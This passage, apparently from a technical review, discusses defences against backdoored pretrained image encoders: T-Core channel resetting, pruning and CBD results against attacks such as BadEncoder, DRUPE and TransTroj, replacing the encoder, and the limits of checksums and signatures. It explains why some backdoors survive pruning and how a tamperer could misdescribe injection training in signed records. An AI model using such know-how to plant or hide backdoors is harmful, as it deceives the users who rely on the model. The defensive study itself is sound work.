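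$$\min_{m}\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{trusted}}}\big[\mathcal L(f(g(x;m\odot\hat\theta)),y)\big]$$

Channels that help the model recover keep high mask values. T-Core returns to the original encoder and keeps the 90% of channels with the highest values. It resets the other channels to random weights and trains them together with a new head. It gradually adds more pictures to the trusted set as the model improves.

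Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders and report that none of the 14 defences they compared matched it. Two of the attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE, pull the embeddings of triggered pictures towards those of reference images of the target class, so the tests covered embedding alignment, but they did not include TransTroj.

Their tests of older methods also show why such attacks are hard to remove. Channel Lipschitz pruning removes channels whose weights allow the largest changes in output, on the theory that a trigger needs them. In a classifier with a BadNets backdoor, those channels tended to respond most to the trigger. In an encoder attacked with DRUPE, they found no clear relationship between a channel's weights and its response to the trigger, and pruning lowered accuracy and attack success rate almost together at every threshold they tried.

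The two attacks differed even more clearly under CBD, a training method that tries to avoid learning the features of a deliberately backdoored model. In this test, the trigger was in the user's traffic-sign data as well as in the encoder. At one setting, CBD cut BadEncoder's ASR from 99.71% to 0.19% and accuracy from 79.41% to 54.04%. DRUPE's ASR was still 93.28% at that setting, while accuracy fell from 74.71% to 39.46%.

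T-Core chooses channels better than these methods or fine-pruning do, because it measures how useful a channel is instead of how active it is. But TransTroj's trigger imitates a class that the user wants to recognise, so the channels it relies on are probably useful too, and T-Core would tend to keep them. Wang's pruning test also gives reason to doubt T-Core, because the backdoor mostly survived the loss of half the channels and T-Core resets only a tenth. Training the reset channels might still make a difference, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

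### Replacing the encoder

Instead of treating the suspect encoder, the user can discard it and fine-tune a copy from a trusted source. On the pet dataset, a model built from a clean ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 88.09%, almost nine points higher than after resetting four layers and eleven points higher than after pruning half the channels. The user has to repeat the fine-tuning, as with re-initialisation.

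Replacement removes everything the attacker put into the weights, but the ASR may stay above the base rate because TransTroj's trigger may also work on models built from the clean encoder. The ASR on those models is still unknown, but it would be the right figure to compare the other treatments against. If the trigger alone succeeded 20% of the time, a treatment that left an ASR of 20% could have removed the whole backdoor, and a user who wanted a lower rate would need a defence against adversarial perturbations.

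Replacement is only possible if a clean version exists. If the original publisher planted the backdoor, every official copy has it, and the user has to choose another publisher's encoder or train one from scratch. If the model is several generations removed from its original, the user can go back to a clean ancestor but must repeat all the later training, often without the data other people used for it.

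### What checksums and signatures establish

To replace an encoder safely, the user has to know that the new file comes from the trusted publisher. The user can check this with a cryptographic checksum, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the code, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. If the checksum of the download matches the one the publisher announced, the user has the file the publisher meant to release.

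Comparing checksums works only if the announced checksum comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. An outsider who uploads a backdoored copy can compute its checksum and display it on the same page, so the downloaded file will match it.

A digital signature addresses this. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the weights can't sign the new checksum without the secret key. For example, if OpenAI signed its models and users checked the signatures, a repository that imitated OpenAI's name would fail the check. The user still has to obtain the right public key, and the publisher has to keep the secret key safe.

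Neither tool examines how the model behaves, so both checks will succeed if the publisher plants a backdoor and signs the result. They will also succeed if someone else tampers with the training data or weights before the publisher signs the file.

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either. Compressing a model, converting it to another file format or fine-tuning it for an honest purpose also changes the checksum. If someone claims only to have converted a model, the user can repeat the conversion on the original and compare the results. Fine-tuning is harder to check this way, because even honest fine-tuning changes many weights and can give slightly different results each time it is run.

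Signed records could help when several people have trained a model in turn. Each person would sign a statement listing the checksums of the model they started from, the data they used and the model they released. A user could then trace the model back to its origin and see who was responsible for each step. But a signature proves only who made the statement. Someone who carried out injection training could describe it as ordinary fine-tuning, and the checksums would still match.
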